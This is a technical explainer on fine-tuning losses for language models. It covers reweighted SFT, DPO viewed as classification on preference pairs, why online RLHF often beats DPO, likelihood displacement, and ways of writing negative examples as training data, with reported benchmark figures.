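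Log loss pushes hardest on unlikely answers, as the table shows. Whether this is harmful depends on whether those answers contain new information or noise, which the algebra does not determine.

The difference in generalization may instead come from SFT's training data. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that SFT generalizes to new mixtures of problems if the solution methods those problems need were common enough in its training data. In the same model, reinforcement learning generalizes to every mixture. If this explanation is right, better data could close the gap without any change to the loss.

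Rewriting SFT as reinforcement learning suggested one candidate for a better weight. *InfoSFT* (2026) treats SFT and DFT as two members of a family of weights and derives another from the aim of matching the whole population of expert answers. Choosing between these candidates requires experiments.

### Where the new weight helped

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned five models on 100,000 worked mathematics solutions. These are the average accuracies on five mathematics tests:

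| Model | Before training | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.2% | 3.2% | 4.7% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.0% | 6.3% | 11.0% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.6% | 9.8% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9% | 18.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3% | 23.6% | 37.2% |

DFT also did better than SFT on code. A 7-billion-parameter coding model scored 62.2% on one programming test before fine-tuning, 54.9% after SFT, and 67.7% after DFT.

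The identity suggests weighting each whole answer by its probability, but that probability is tiny. If a model gives each of 200 tokens a probability of 0.9, the answer's probability is about $7 \times 10^{-10}$. In these experiments, Wu and colleagues therefore weight each token by its own probability. When they tried the whole-answer weight on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy was 15.8%, no better than before training. A separate identity holds for the token version, with a reward of 1 for guessing the next token correctly. But as Li, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, the preceding text still comes from the recorded answer, so the model never has to continue from its own mistakes, as it would have to in reinforcement learning.

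The size of the gain also depends on the test. On problems from the MATH collection, Wu and colleagues report 43.8% for SFT and 64.9% for DFT with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Gan and colleagues trained the same model on data from the same source and got 60.7% and 64.4%. The two groups must have tested differently, because the untrained model scored 31.7% in the first study and 46.5% in the second. One possible reason is that Wu and colleagues sampled answers directly from the model's probabilities. This lowers the score of a model that leaves some probability on stray tokens, and DFT removes much of that probability. Part of the original gain may therefore come from sharper predictions rather than better reasoning.

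Li, Qiu and colleagues tested the loss $-p$ on several kinds of task and found that the result depends on how familiar the material already is:

| Task and model | Typical probability of training tokens before SFT | Log loss | $-p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 22.7% | 36.5% |
| Medical questions, LLaMA-3.1-8B | about 0.5 | 47.2% | 45.9% |
| Unfamiliar text puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | about 0.01 | 35.2% | 0% |

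Slow learning from small probabilities would predict the puzzle result. Wu and colleagues themselves found a similar limit with factual questions, where SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6% and DFT lowered it to 30.1%. In a controlled test on synthetic data, *Data Difficulty and the Generalization--Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that DFT could beat SFT when the examples were too hard for the size of the dataset, but struggled to fit very complex data.

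DFT's benefit for code has not always reappeared either. Li, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with small add-on matrices instead of changing all its parameters. On mathematics, DFT scored 34.7% and SFT scored 20.0%. On code, DFT scored 40.0%, barely above the untrained model's 39.7%, while SFT scored 45.7%.

The exact weight seems to matter little where the method works. Li, Qiu and colleagues also used ordinary log loss but skipped every token with probability below 0.2. On mathematics, this reached 38.2% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, slightly more than the loss $-p$ did. The improvement therefore requires neither the factor $p$ nor its derivation from reinforcement learning.

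### Limiting the drift

Under DFT, tokens to which the model already assigns a higher probability get larger weights, which raises their probability further. *PriFT* (2026) found that this moves a model further from its pretrained version than SFT does. Zhu and colleagues' remedy, Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning, adds a penalty of $0.05 \times \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{base}} \,\|\, \pi)$, where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the model before fine-tuning. Because $\pi_{\text{base}}$ comes first in the KL divergence, the penalty has the same gradient as log loss on soft labels from the base model, so adding it is equivalent to adding training data.

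On medical questions with 10,000 training examples, LLaMA-2-7B averaged 31.4% before training, 33.4% after SFT, 29.2% after DFT and 42.0% after anchored training. Adding an anchor to plain SFT gave only 31.0%, so the benefit came from combining the anchor with DFT. With 100,000 examples, DFT rose to 38.1%, ahead of SFT's 35.7% and close to the anchored version's 40.0%. On mathematics, anchoring made little difference at 10,000 and 30,000 examples and added roughly four points at 100,000. The gains did not carry over well to Gan and colleagues' six mathematics tests, where anchored training averaged higher than SFT for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model (58.5% against 53.6%) but lower for three other models.

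A simpler way to stop the feedback is to take the weights from a frozen copy of the initial model, as *PriFT* proposes. A designer can then compute all the weights before training. Hu and colleagues show that the optimum is then proportional to the data's frequencies times the frozen model's probabilities. With the 60/40 records and the running example's starting policy, the products are $0.6 \times 0.3$ for B and $0.4 \times 0.1$ for C, which normalize to 82% and 18%. Their own method also gives the frozen copy the correct final answer while it computes the weights, so that tokens leading to that answer get more weight.

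*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* keeps the inverse-probability weight but limits its effect. It treats every recorded token as an action with a constant reward of 1 and maximizes $\pi/\pi_{\text{old}}$, where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is a recent copy of the model. Right after each copy, the gradient equals the SFT gradient. Once a token's probability has risen 28% above its value in the copy, its gradient is zero until the next copy. A token that starts at 0.1 therefore needs about nine copies to reach 0.9, unless training on other tokens also raises its probability.

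The proximal method only slightly reduces accuracy on the training task, and it protects other abilities. After training on mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 48.0% on mathematics tests with SFT and 47.0% with the proximal method. On seven other tests, it averaged 57.9% with SFT and 61.3% with the proximal method, while Llama3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 50.5% and 59.3%. For both models, more than half of the gain on the other tests came from IFEval, the instruction-following test.

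### Weighting by success rate

In *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) use reinforcement learning to derive a weight for each problem. Suppose the model solves a problem with probability $s$. If the program subtracts the average reward, each correct answer has a weight of $1-s$, and the model produces correct answers with frequency $s$. Wen and colleagues replace the model's correct answers with the recorded one and set the frequency to 1, but keep the weight. The result is SFT with each example weighted by $1-s$. The program estimates this weight by sampling two answers and grading them.

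This is not an identity, as they acknowledge. Setting $s$ to 1 in both places would have made every weight zero. The weighting also has the opposite tendency to DFT's, since it gives more weight to problems the model fails, while DFT gives less weight to tokens to which the model assigns low probability. The two are compatible because one compares problems and the other compares tokens, but the contrast shows how much freedom the reinforcement-learning view leaves in choosing a weight.

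Wen and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on 10,000 mathematics questions and compared the method with SFT and with GRPO, a policy-gradient method that scores each sampled answer against others for the same prompt. On 500 problems from MATH, the results were:

| Model size | Before training | SFT | Self-weighted | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 22.0% | 24.2% | 24.2% | 36.2% |
| 1.7 billion | 56.4% | 52.2% | 57.4% | 59.4% |
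| 4 billion | 69.6% | 76.4% | 79.0% | 71.4% |

Random weights with the same average reached 21.4% on the smallest model, compared with 24.0% for success-rate weights. This suggests the method does more than shrink the steps, though the difference is only 13 problems.

### Preparing a model for reinforcement learning

Developers often follow SFT with reinforcement learning, so the best weight for SFT may not be the one that gives the best model before reinforcement learning. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, fine-tuned models on logic puzzles with a range of losses and then gave them all the same reinforcement learning, which changed the ranking of the losses considerably. For Qwen3-1.7B, log loss restricted to tokens that already had high probability under the model gave the best score before reinforcement learning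 and the worst after it. The same kind of loss had matched $-p$ on mathematics.

Their own method, PEAR, weights each token by the model's probability of the rest of the recorded answer, divided by the probability that the source of the data gave it. If the source continued with probability 0.72 and the model would do so with probability 0.02, the token before that continuation gets a weight of about 0.03, because the model would rarely produce that continuation during reinforcement learning. The program limits these ratios because their products over long answers vary enormously.

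After reinforcement learning, Qwen3-1.7B solved 38.3% of the logic puzzles on the first try when it had started from PEAR, and 13.1% when it had started from plain SFT. This is the largest such gain Zhang and colleagues report, but PEAR also beat plain SFT consistently across their six models.

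## Is direct preference optimization classification on preference pairs?

The methods so far need either a recorded answer or a number that scores each answer. Developers often have only people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. The usual way to use these choices is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has two stages. The first trains a separate network, the reward model, to predict the choices, and the second uses reinforcement learning to train the policy on the reward model's scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) reduced the two stages to a single loss on the policy's own probabilities. This method (DPO) needs no reward model and draws no new answers during training.

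### From choices to a loss

The derivation starts from the Bradley-Terry model of choice. It assumes that every answer has a hidden reward $r$, and that people prefer answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(r(y_1) - r(y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

With the running example's rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for A, B and C, people would choose C over B 73% of the time and C over A 88% of the time. These percentages depend only on the differences between rewards, so adding a constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change them.

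RLHF looks for the policy that maximizes $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, where the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually the model after SFT. This is the penalized objective of advantage-weighted regression with the reference in place of the old policy, so the solution has the same form:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}.$$

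For a language model, $Z$ is a sum over every possible answer, which is far too expensive to compute. But we can take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z.$$

The best policy therefore contains the rewards, up to a constant. With $\beta = 1$, the running example gives:

| Answer | Reward | Reference probability | Best probability | Log of their ratio |
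|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.60 | 0.28 | −0.77 |
| B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| C | 2 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 1.23 |

Each log-ratio is 0.77 below the reward, so the differences are the same in both columns. The Bradley-Terry model uses only differences, so $\beta \log Z$ cancels. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues then put the model in training, $\pi$, in the place of $\pi^*$, and minimize log loss on the recorded choices. If people preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, the loss is

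$$-\log \sigma(\beta m), \qquad m = \log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}.$$

The margin $m$ measures how far training has shifted the odds towards the preferred answer.

### What the classifier predicts

DPO is literally classification. Each example is a prompt with two answers, the label records which answer people preferred, and the classifier's score is $\beta m$. Applying $\sigma$ to the score gives the predicted probability of the recorded choice. The score depends on both answers, so DPO does not classify single answers as good or bad.

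The loss is still log loss, as in SFT, but it scores a predicted choice between two answers instead of a predicted answer.

The setting $\beta$ determines how far the policy has to move to fit a preference. If people choose C over B 73% of the time, the best score is 1. With $\beta = 1$, the margin is 1, and the odds of C against B rise by a factor of 2.7. With $\beta = 0.1$, the default in the original experiments, the margin is 10, and the odds rise by a factor of about 22,000. If the dataset has only one judgement per pair, a flexible model can keep lowering the loss forever by widening the margin.

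### The gradient and its moving weight

One downhill step on a pair moves the parameters in proportion to

$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big[\nabla \log \pi(y_w) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l)\big].$$

The bracket is the SFT step on the preferred answer minus the SFT step on the rejected one. The weight $\sigma(-\beta m)$ is the probability the classifier currently assigns to the wrong choice. Training starts from the reference policy, so every margin is initially 0 and every pair has a weight of 0.5. With $\beta = 0.1$, a pair with a margin of 20 has a weight of $\sigma(-2)$, about 0.12, and one with a margin of −20 has a weight of about 0.88.

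For the pair in which C beat B, the bracket comes to

$$(-0.6,\,-0.3,\,0.9) - (-0.6,\,0.7,\,-0.1) = (0,\,-1,\,1).$$

The two SFT steps both lower A's score by 0.6, so A's score stays where it was.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues also tried raising the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowering that of the rejected one, without a weight that changes during training. On summarization, the model ended up repeating a single word. Without such a weight, nothing slows training down, because the log-probability of a rejected answer can fall without limit.

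Only the pairs and their labels are data in the ordinary sense. The weight on each pair changes with the current model, and the minus sign gives the rejected answer a negative weight, which no example in the fixed datasets of the earlier sections can have. The reference model also comes from outside the preference data. It adds one number per pair to the loss, which can be computed in advance and stored with the pair but doesn't come from human judgement.

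### When the two routes share an optimum

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that RLHF and DPO have the same optimum under certain conditions. The core of the argument is short. Suppose that every reward the reward model can express has the form $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for some policy the designer could have trained directly, up to a constant for each prompt. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy behind the reward that fits the pairs best. The reinforcement-learning stage then maximizes

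$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\beta \log \frac{\hat\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi),$$

and the maximum is at $\pi = \hat\pi$, the policy that DPO finds in one stage.

The result requires both routes to use the same pairs, reference policy and $\beta$, and to solve their optimization problems exactly. The policy network must be able to represent the solution, and the reference policy must give every answer nonzero probability. Both routes must fit the Bradley-Terry model, but people's preferences need not follow it. If they don't, the two routes still share an optimum, but it may not be what people want. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) lists two common violations of the model: cyclic preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, and groups of annotators who want different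 things.

A shared set of optima can also be large. If the pairs only compare A with B, the DPO loss depends only on the ratio of their probabilities. The policies (0.28, 0.38, 0.34) and (0.03, 0.04, 0.93) have the same ratio, up to rounding, and therefore the same loss, although the second almost always answers C. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) points out that the usual claim of equivalence assumes the learned reward is right for every answer, which no finite dataset guarantees. It also proves that DPO needs broader coverage than RLHF if the reward model's outputs are bounded.

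Swamy and colleagues prove a stronger match for a variant of DPO that uses each recorded answer as the preferred one and a fresh sample from the model as the rejected one. If the loss is linear in the margin instead of logistic, the rejected samples contribute nothing to the gradient on average, by the score identity, so the method has the same expected gradient as SFT.

### Why RLHF often does better in practice

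The first experiments favoured DPO. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues tested it on summarizing Reddit posts. As judged by GPT-4, their DPO model beat human-written summaries about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for a model trained with PPO, a standard policy-gradient method. Most later comparisons favoured PPO, but they often changed both the optimizer and the data.

Swamy and colleagues removed that difference by using DPO for both routes. For offline training, they used the human pairs. For online training, they first trained a reward model on the same pairs, starting from the same SFT model. They then sampled 25 summaries of each post from the policy, ranked them with the reward model, and used the best and worst as a new pair for DPO. The two runs had the same settings and number of gradient steps, yet the online policy won more often when GPT-4o compared the summaries with reference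 summaries. A round of online DPO also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, without new human judgements. When they varied the amount of human data, the gap stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points.

This is puzzling, because the reward model contains no information about human preferences that was not in the pairs. Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations:

| Possible reason for the gap | Test | Result |
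|---|---|---|
| Online training stays closer to the reference | Same form of penalty in both | The gap remained |
| Extra samples make optimization easier | Nearly three times as many prompts | Almost no improvement |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | Human pairs replaced by pairs from one model, labelled by GPT-4o | An online round still improved the DPO policy |
| Reward models generalize better to unfamiliar answers | Comparison on familiar answers too | Reward models were already better there |

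Their own explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A network may need fewer examples to learn a simple function, so the reward model learns more from the same pairs. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are optimal for simple rewards, whereas DPO searches among all policies. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) show in *From r to Q* that a DPO model's score for each token acts as an estimate of the total reward still to come. This helps explain why DPO might be harder, since it has to learn what every partial answer could lead to, while a reward model only judges finished answers.

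If the explanation is right, the gap should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. In one test, the summaries were only two words long, and online training added at most about one point. In another, the reward counted words that appeared in the same order as in a human's summary of the post. A judge would have to memorize the human summaries, and could then write them too. Online training gave no improvement in that test.

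Both results fit the explanation, but neither rules out others. With two-word summaries, there are also far fewer possible answers for the preference pairs to cover. In the other test, the reward model may have been too inaccurate to help.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, challenge the related idea that a DPO model judges answers less accurately than an ordinary reward model because it must also learn to write good ones. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. When its log-ratios were used to compare routes, the DPO model picked the correct one in 99.3% of test pairs, even though it could not produce any correct routes. An ordinary reward model picked the correct route in 98.0%.

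They also prove that, in general, a DPO model can score every correct answer above every wrong one by $\delta$ even if training has raised the probability of answering correctly by at most a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is about 22,000. If the reference model was right once in a trillion attempts, the trained model could still be right only once in about 45 million.

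In their account, DPO models judge worse because they depend more on exact wording. Raising one answer's log-ratio can leave a paraphrase's log-ratio unchanged or lower it. Across six language models, ordinary reward models held up better when the researchers paraphrased or translated the answers, while the DPO versions did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code. This is evidence against a general rule that judging through a policy is harder, though writing may still be harder to learn in summarization.

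### Why both probabilities can fall

DPO often makes the preferred answer less likely. This can happen because the loss depends only on the margin. If the preferred answer's log-probability falls by 10 and the rejected answer's by 30, the margin grows by 20 and the loss goes down.

Sometimes the preferred response's probability should fall. In the running example with $\beta = 0.25$, the best policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.002, 0.05 and 0.95. People prefer B to A, but both should lose probability because C is better than either.

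If every answer has its own score, a small step on a single pair always raises the preferred answer's log-probability, in proportion to $1 - \pi(y_w) + \pi(y_l)$. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports the same result for single, isolated steps on a language model. But the log-probabilities of answers with similar meanings also rose, and the paper suggests that when a dataset contains many related answers, these side effects can lower the log-probabilities of preferred answers.

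An example adapted from Song, Swamy and colleagues shows how sharing parameters can do this with just one pair. Three answers, D, E and F, start out equally likely, and the model computes their scores from two parameters $u$ and $v$:

- D's score is $u$
- E's score is $(u+v)/2$
- F's score is $v$

The data contain only D and E, and people prefer E. The DPO step lowers $u$ and raises $v$ by the same amount, so E's score stays the same while F's rises. Once the scores have moved by $-t$, 0 and $t$, E's probability is $1/(e^{-t} + 1 + e^{t})$, which falls from a third as $t$ grows. With true rewards of 1, 5.5 and 10 and $\beta = 1$, training settles at $t = 4.5$, where F has 98.9% of the probability and E has 1.1%. (The printed example has these rewards in the opposite order, which would make F the worst answer.)

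Here the model has correctly extrapolated to an answer that nobody rated. Song, Swamy and colleagues found the same in a simulation with 100 answers described by 16 features. Under both DPO and online reinforcement learning, preferred answers became less likely and the unseen best answer became more likely. When they removed the shared features, DPO raised the probability of unseen answers regardless of quality. This can happen in the running example if B beats A in the only pair. Since A starts out more likely than B, lowering A's score and raising B's by the same amount frees some probability, and part of it goes to C even if C is terrible.

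Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, document the harmful case, which they call catastrophic likelihood displacement. They trained models on a single prompt at a time, with one-word answers. When a 1-billion-parameter model was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and the probability of "Yes" rose. Their explanation is similar to the example with D, E and F. A language model has a vector for each token, and the DPO step moves the model's internal state along the difference between the two tokens' vectors. If the tokens have similar meanings, most of what their vectors share cancels, and moving along the remaining direction can make an unrelated or opposite word more likely.

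The same thing happened with longer answers. Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer some refusals of unsafe requests to other responses reduced its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs whose two answers had the most similar internal representations prevented most of the drop, and worked better than adding an SFT loss on the preferred answers. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still lists displacement as a weakness of DPO and links it to pairs with similar answers.

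Useful extrapolation and harmful displacement are thus compatible accounts of the same mechanism. They differ in which answers gain the probability, and the loss on the pairs doesn't measure that.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues attribute the decline to the choice of reference policy. Developers often fine-tune on the preferred answers first, so those answers resemble samples from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Over such samples, the average log-ratio is

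$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big] = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi),$$

which becomes negative as soon as the policy moves away from the reference. This explains a common case but not all of them, since Razin, Malladi and colleagues also saw preferred answers fall in models that had skipped the SFT stage.

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace the problem to the derivation itself. The DPO loss follows from the RLHF objective, but they show that it also follows from a version that penalizes movement only on answers in the dataset. If some answer outside the dataset has a reward $r_{\max}$ at least as high as any inside it, the solution for the answers in the dataset is

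$$\pi(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{(r(y)-r_{\max})/\beta - 1}.$$

Each of them keeps at most 37% of its original probability. With only A and B in the dataset and $\beta = 1$, this gives the policy (0.03, 0.04, 0.93) from earlier. The proof shows that the DPO loss allows this outcome, but doesn't show that training leads to it.

In their experiments, Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on pairs of summaries for four passes through the data. Of the preferred summaries that had become less likely after the first pass, 99.63% became even less likely in every later pass. With a modified loss that penalizes such drops more heavily, the figure was 4.21%. *ACPO* (2026) reports that in models that handle images and text, the probability of preferred answers rose briefly, then fell along with that of the rejected ones.

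In Pipano and colleagues' experiments, DPO's win rate against the starting model fell from 51.8% after one pass through the training data to 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. The modified loss stayed near 51%, so it prevented the decline but barely improved on the starting model. A fall in the preferred answers' probability is a poor warning sign on its own. After one pass, DPO had already made many preferred answers less likely, but its summaries were at least as good as those from the modified loss.

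## Can negative examples be written as training data?

The rejected answer in a DPO pair has a negative weight, and so does any answer with a negative reward in reinforcement learning. To write such an example as ordinary data, we need positive examples that change the model in the same way.

### Two possible answers

If there are only two possible answers, the positive example is the other answer. Outcome-weighted learning, a statistical method for choosing between medical treatments, can make use of this. It trains a classifier to predict which treatment each past patient received, and weights each patient by how well they did. Suppose a patient did badly on treatment 1 and has a weight of −2. The designer changes the label to treatment 2 and the weight to 2. A classifier that avoids one treatment has to choose the other, so

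$$-2\cdot\mathbf{1}(h \ne 1) = 2\cdot\mathbf{1}(h \ne 2) - 2,$$

where $h$ is the classifier's choice. Flipping the label changes the weighted error only by a constant.

With log loss, the flipped label gives $-\log \pi(2)$, which equals $-\log(1-\pi(1))$. This is the unlikelihood loss, which Welleck and colleagues introduced in 2020 to discourage unwanted text. Negating the log loss instead gives $\log \pi(1)$. Its step is the flipped-label step multiplied by $\pi(2)/\pi(1)$, a weight that changes with the model.

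### Labels supplied by the current model

With three or more answers, avoiding one of them leaves open which of the others to give. The score identity settles this for a single step. Since the average of $\nabla \log \pi(y)$ over the model's own answers is zero, we can move the term for an unwanted answer A to the other side:

$$-\nabla \log \pi(A) = \sum_{y \ne A} \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi(A)}\,\nabla \log \pi(y).$$

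Pushing A down is therefore the same as training on every other answer in proportion to its current probability. In the running example, where A, B and C have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the weights are $0.3/0.6 = 0.5$ on B and $0.1/0.6 = 0.167$ on C. The table of gradients confirms it:

$$0.5\,(-0.6,\,0.7,\,-0.1) + 0.167\,(-0.6,\,-0.3,\,0.9) = (-0.4,\,0.3,\,0.1),$$

which is minus the gradient for A.

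Other penalties on A have the same direction and a different length. For an unwanted answer with probability $p$, three common choices compare as follows:

| Loss | Weights on B and C at $p = 0.6$ | Total weight at $p = 0.01$ | Push on A's score at $p = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negated log loss, $\log p$ | 0.5 and 0.167 | 99 | −0.99 |
| Unlikelihood, $-\log(1-p)$ | 0.75 and 0.25 | 1 | −0.01 |
| The probability itself, $p$ | 0.3 and 0.1 | 0.99 | −0.0099 |

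The unlikelihood weights always sum to 1, because they are the model's own probabilities with A removed and the rest rescaled. The weights for the negated log loss grow without bound as the model's probability for A approaches zero. The push this loss exerts on A's score stays below 1, because the labels by then nearly match the model's own probabilities, but it does not shrink, so training keeps lowering A's score long after A has practically disappeared.

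A negative example is thus a positive example with a soft label that has to be computed from the current model. A fixed dataset can't hold this label because it changes as the model trains. Suppose we write down the first unlikelihood label, 75% B and 25% C, and train on it. The policy settles at exactly those frequencies. If the program instead recomputes the label at every step, B's score rises faster than C's because B is more likely. With small steps, C's probability first climbs from 0.10 to about 0.12 and then falls. When A is down to 0.01, B has 0.95 and C only 0.04, so a designer who only wanted to remove A has also lost most of C. All three losses in the table follow this path, at different speeds.

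### Freezing the labels

Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi (2024), in *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training*, object to both the negated log loss and the unlikelihood loss on these grounds. Either loss is lowest when the unwanted tokens have zero probability, wherever that probability has gone. Their method uses the frozen label instead. For each flagged token, the target is the original model's distribution with that token removed and the rest rescaled:

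$$q(y) \propto \pi_{\text{orig}}(y)\,\mathbf{1}[y \text{ is not flagged}].$$

For all other tokens, the target is the original model's full distribution. Among distributions that avoid the flagged token, $q$ has the smallest KL divergence from the original, $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_{\text{orig}})$. The first step on a flagged token is the same as for the unlikelihood loss, but the optimum is now unique, and the designer can compute every label before training.

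Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi tested this on a 220-million-parameter model that replied to online comments. A classifier found toxic language in 8.2% of its replies. They compared versions that had cut this rate by at least three quarters, using BLEU, a measure of word overlap on which 100 means identical, to check how much the replies had changed otherwise. "Stray marks" are random pairs of question marks in the output:

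| Loss on flagged tokens | Loss on other tokens | BLEU | Stray marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negated log loss | Log loss on the recorded token | 14 | 136 |
| Unlikelihood | Log loss on the recorded token | 37 | 1,122 |
| Frozen soft label | Log loss on the recorded token | 34 | 1 |
| Frozen soft label | Frozen soft label | 61 | 3 |

The original model produced 4 stray marks. The third row differs from the second only in the loss on flagged tokens, so the soft labels on those tokens kept the text clean. The soft labels on all the other tokens kept the replies similar to the original ones.

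The results were less clear for stopping a model from inventing facts in news summaries. For the same reduction in invented facts, one variant of the method had a BLEU of 49, and unlikelihood had 50. With a 1-billion-parameter model, the frozen labels gave a better trade-off only up to a reduction of about half. Beyond that, the older losses preserved more of the original text but added more obvious errors. Training on frozen labels also shifts probability to outputs that nobody flagged, so removing one insult can make a similar one more common.

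Pei, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Self-Distillation*, keep the unlikelihood loss but limit where and how strongly it acts. The model writes an instruction that would lead to poor reasoning on a given problem, such as to be careless. A frozen copy of the model then gives two probabilities for each token of a new solution, one with the instruction, $\pi_{\text{neg}}$, and one without it, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The penalty on a token with current probability $p$ is

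$$\max(0,\ \pi_{\text{neg}} - \pi_{\text{ref}}) \cdot \frac{1}{2-p}.$$

A comma that is equally likely with and without the instruction gets no penalty. The second factor is the unlikelihood loss passed through $\sigma$, which keeps the result between 0.5 and 1. At $p = 0.99$, plain unlikelihood pushes the token's score down by 0.99, but this factor pushes it down by less than 0.01. A weak penalty also keeps the model close to the frozen copy.

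This training never uses the correct answers. Average accuracy across seven mathematics benchmarks rose by 2.3 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, 7.5 for a 4-billion-parameter model and 6.0 for an 8-billion-parameter model. The method also did better than training the model to imitate a copy of itself that had been given the solutions.

### Removing minus signs by shifting the rewards

A designer can also remove negative weights by adding a constant to every reward, which leaves the expected on-policy step unchanged. For example, adding 1 to rewards of −1, 0 and 1 for A, B and C gives 0, 1 and 2. So whether an on-policy example counts as negative depends only on where the designer sets the zero.

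The choice matters once the data are off-policy. Let $\mu$ be the policy that produced the answers. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* proves that subtracting a constant $c$, called a baseline, from every reward adds

$$-c\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \pi)$$

to the loss. A positive baseline pushes the policy away from the old data, and a negative one, which raises all the rewards, pulls it back. At $\pi = \mu$ this term has zero gradient, which is the on-policy result again.

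The running example shows how much this can change. Suppose we freeze the answers from the starting policy and keep training on them in small steps, with each answer's reward as its weight:

| Rewards for A, B, C | Where training leads | Mean reward on the 0–2 scale |
|---|---|---|
| −1, 0, 1 | Always B | 1.0 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 60% B, 40% C | 1.4 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 40% A, 40% B, 20% C | 0.8 |

All three runs start with the same step. On-policy training with any of these rewards would end at C, with a mean reward of 2. In the first row, C disappears even though it is the only answer with a positive weight. The loss there is $0.6 \log \pi(A) - 0.1 \log \pi(C)$, which falls without limit as A becomes rare. Lowering A's probability shifts probability to the likelier of the other two answers, and this outweighs the small positive weight on C.

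### Letting negative weights fade

On-policy training avoids this because an answer that has become rare seldom appears in the data. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* imitates that effect on stored answers. It leaves the weights on positive examples alone and multiplies the weight on each negative example by

$$\min\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)},\ 1\right).$$

Once the model has made a wrong answer a hundred times rarer than it was in the data, that answer's weight falls to a hundredth of what it was. The paper proves that this gives the objective an upper limit, and that any fixed minimum weight on negative examples would remove it. In the example with rewards of −1, 0 and 1, the objective becomes $0.1 \log \pi(C) - \pi(A)$ as soon as A is below its starting probability. The best policy always answers C, even though the data never change. With rewards of 0, 1 and 2, no weights would be negative,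 and the same method would stop at 60% B and 40% C.

In the experiments, Llama 3 8B generated 16 solutions to each of 7,473 grade-school math problems and was then trained on them once, with a reward of 1 for correct solutions and −1 for incorrect ones. Without the fading weight, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. By the end, most outputs lacked the phrase that was supposed to introduce the final answer. With the fading weight, accuracy kept improving and ended well above that of a model trained only on the correct solutions.

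With rewards of 1 and −1, a baseline of $c$ gives right solutions a weight of $1-c$ and wrong ones a weight of $-(1+c)$. Changing the baseline therefore acts like changing the share of right solutions in the data. If half the solutions are right, a baseline of 0.7 reduces the effective share of right ones to $0.3/(0.3+1.7) = 15\%$. Accuracy was highest when this effective share was 10% to 20%, whether the stored data contained 10% or 50% right solutions. The usual baseline, the average reward, would generally give a different share.

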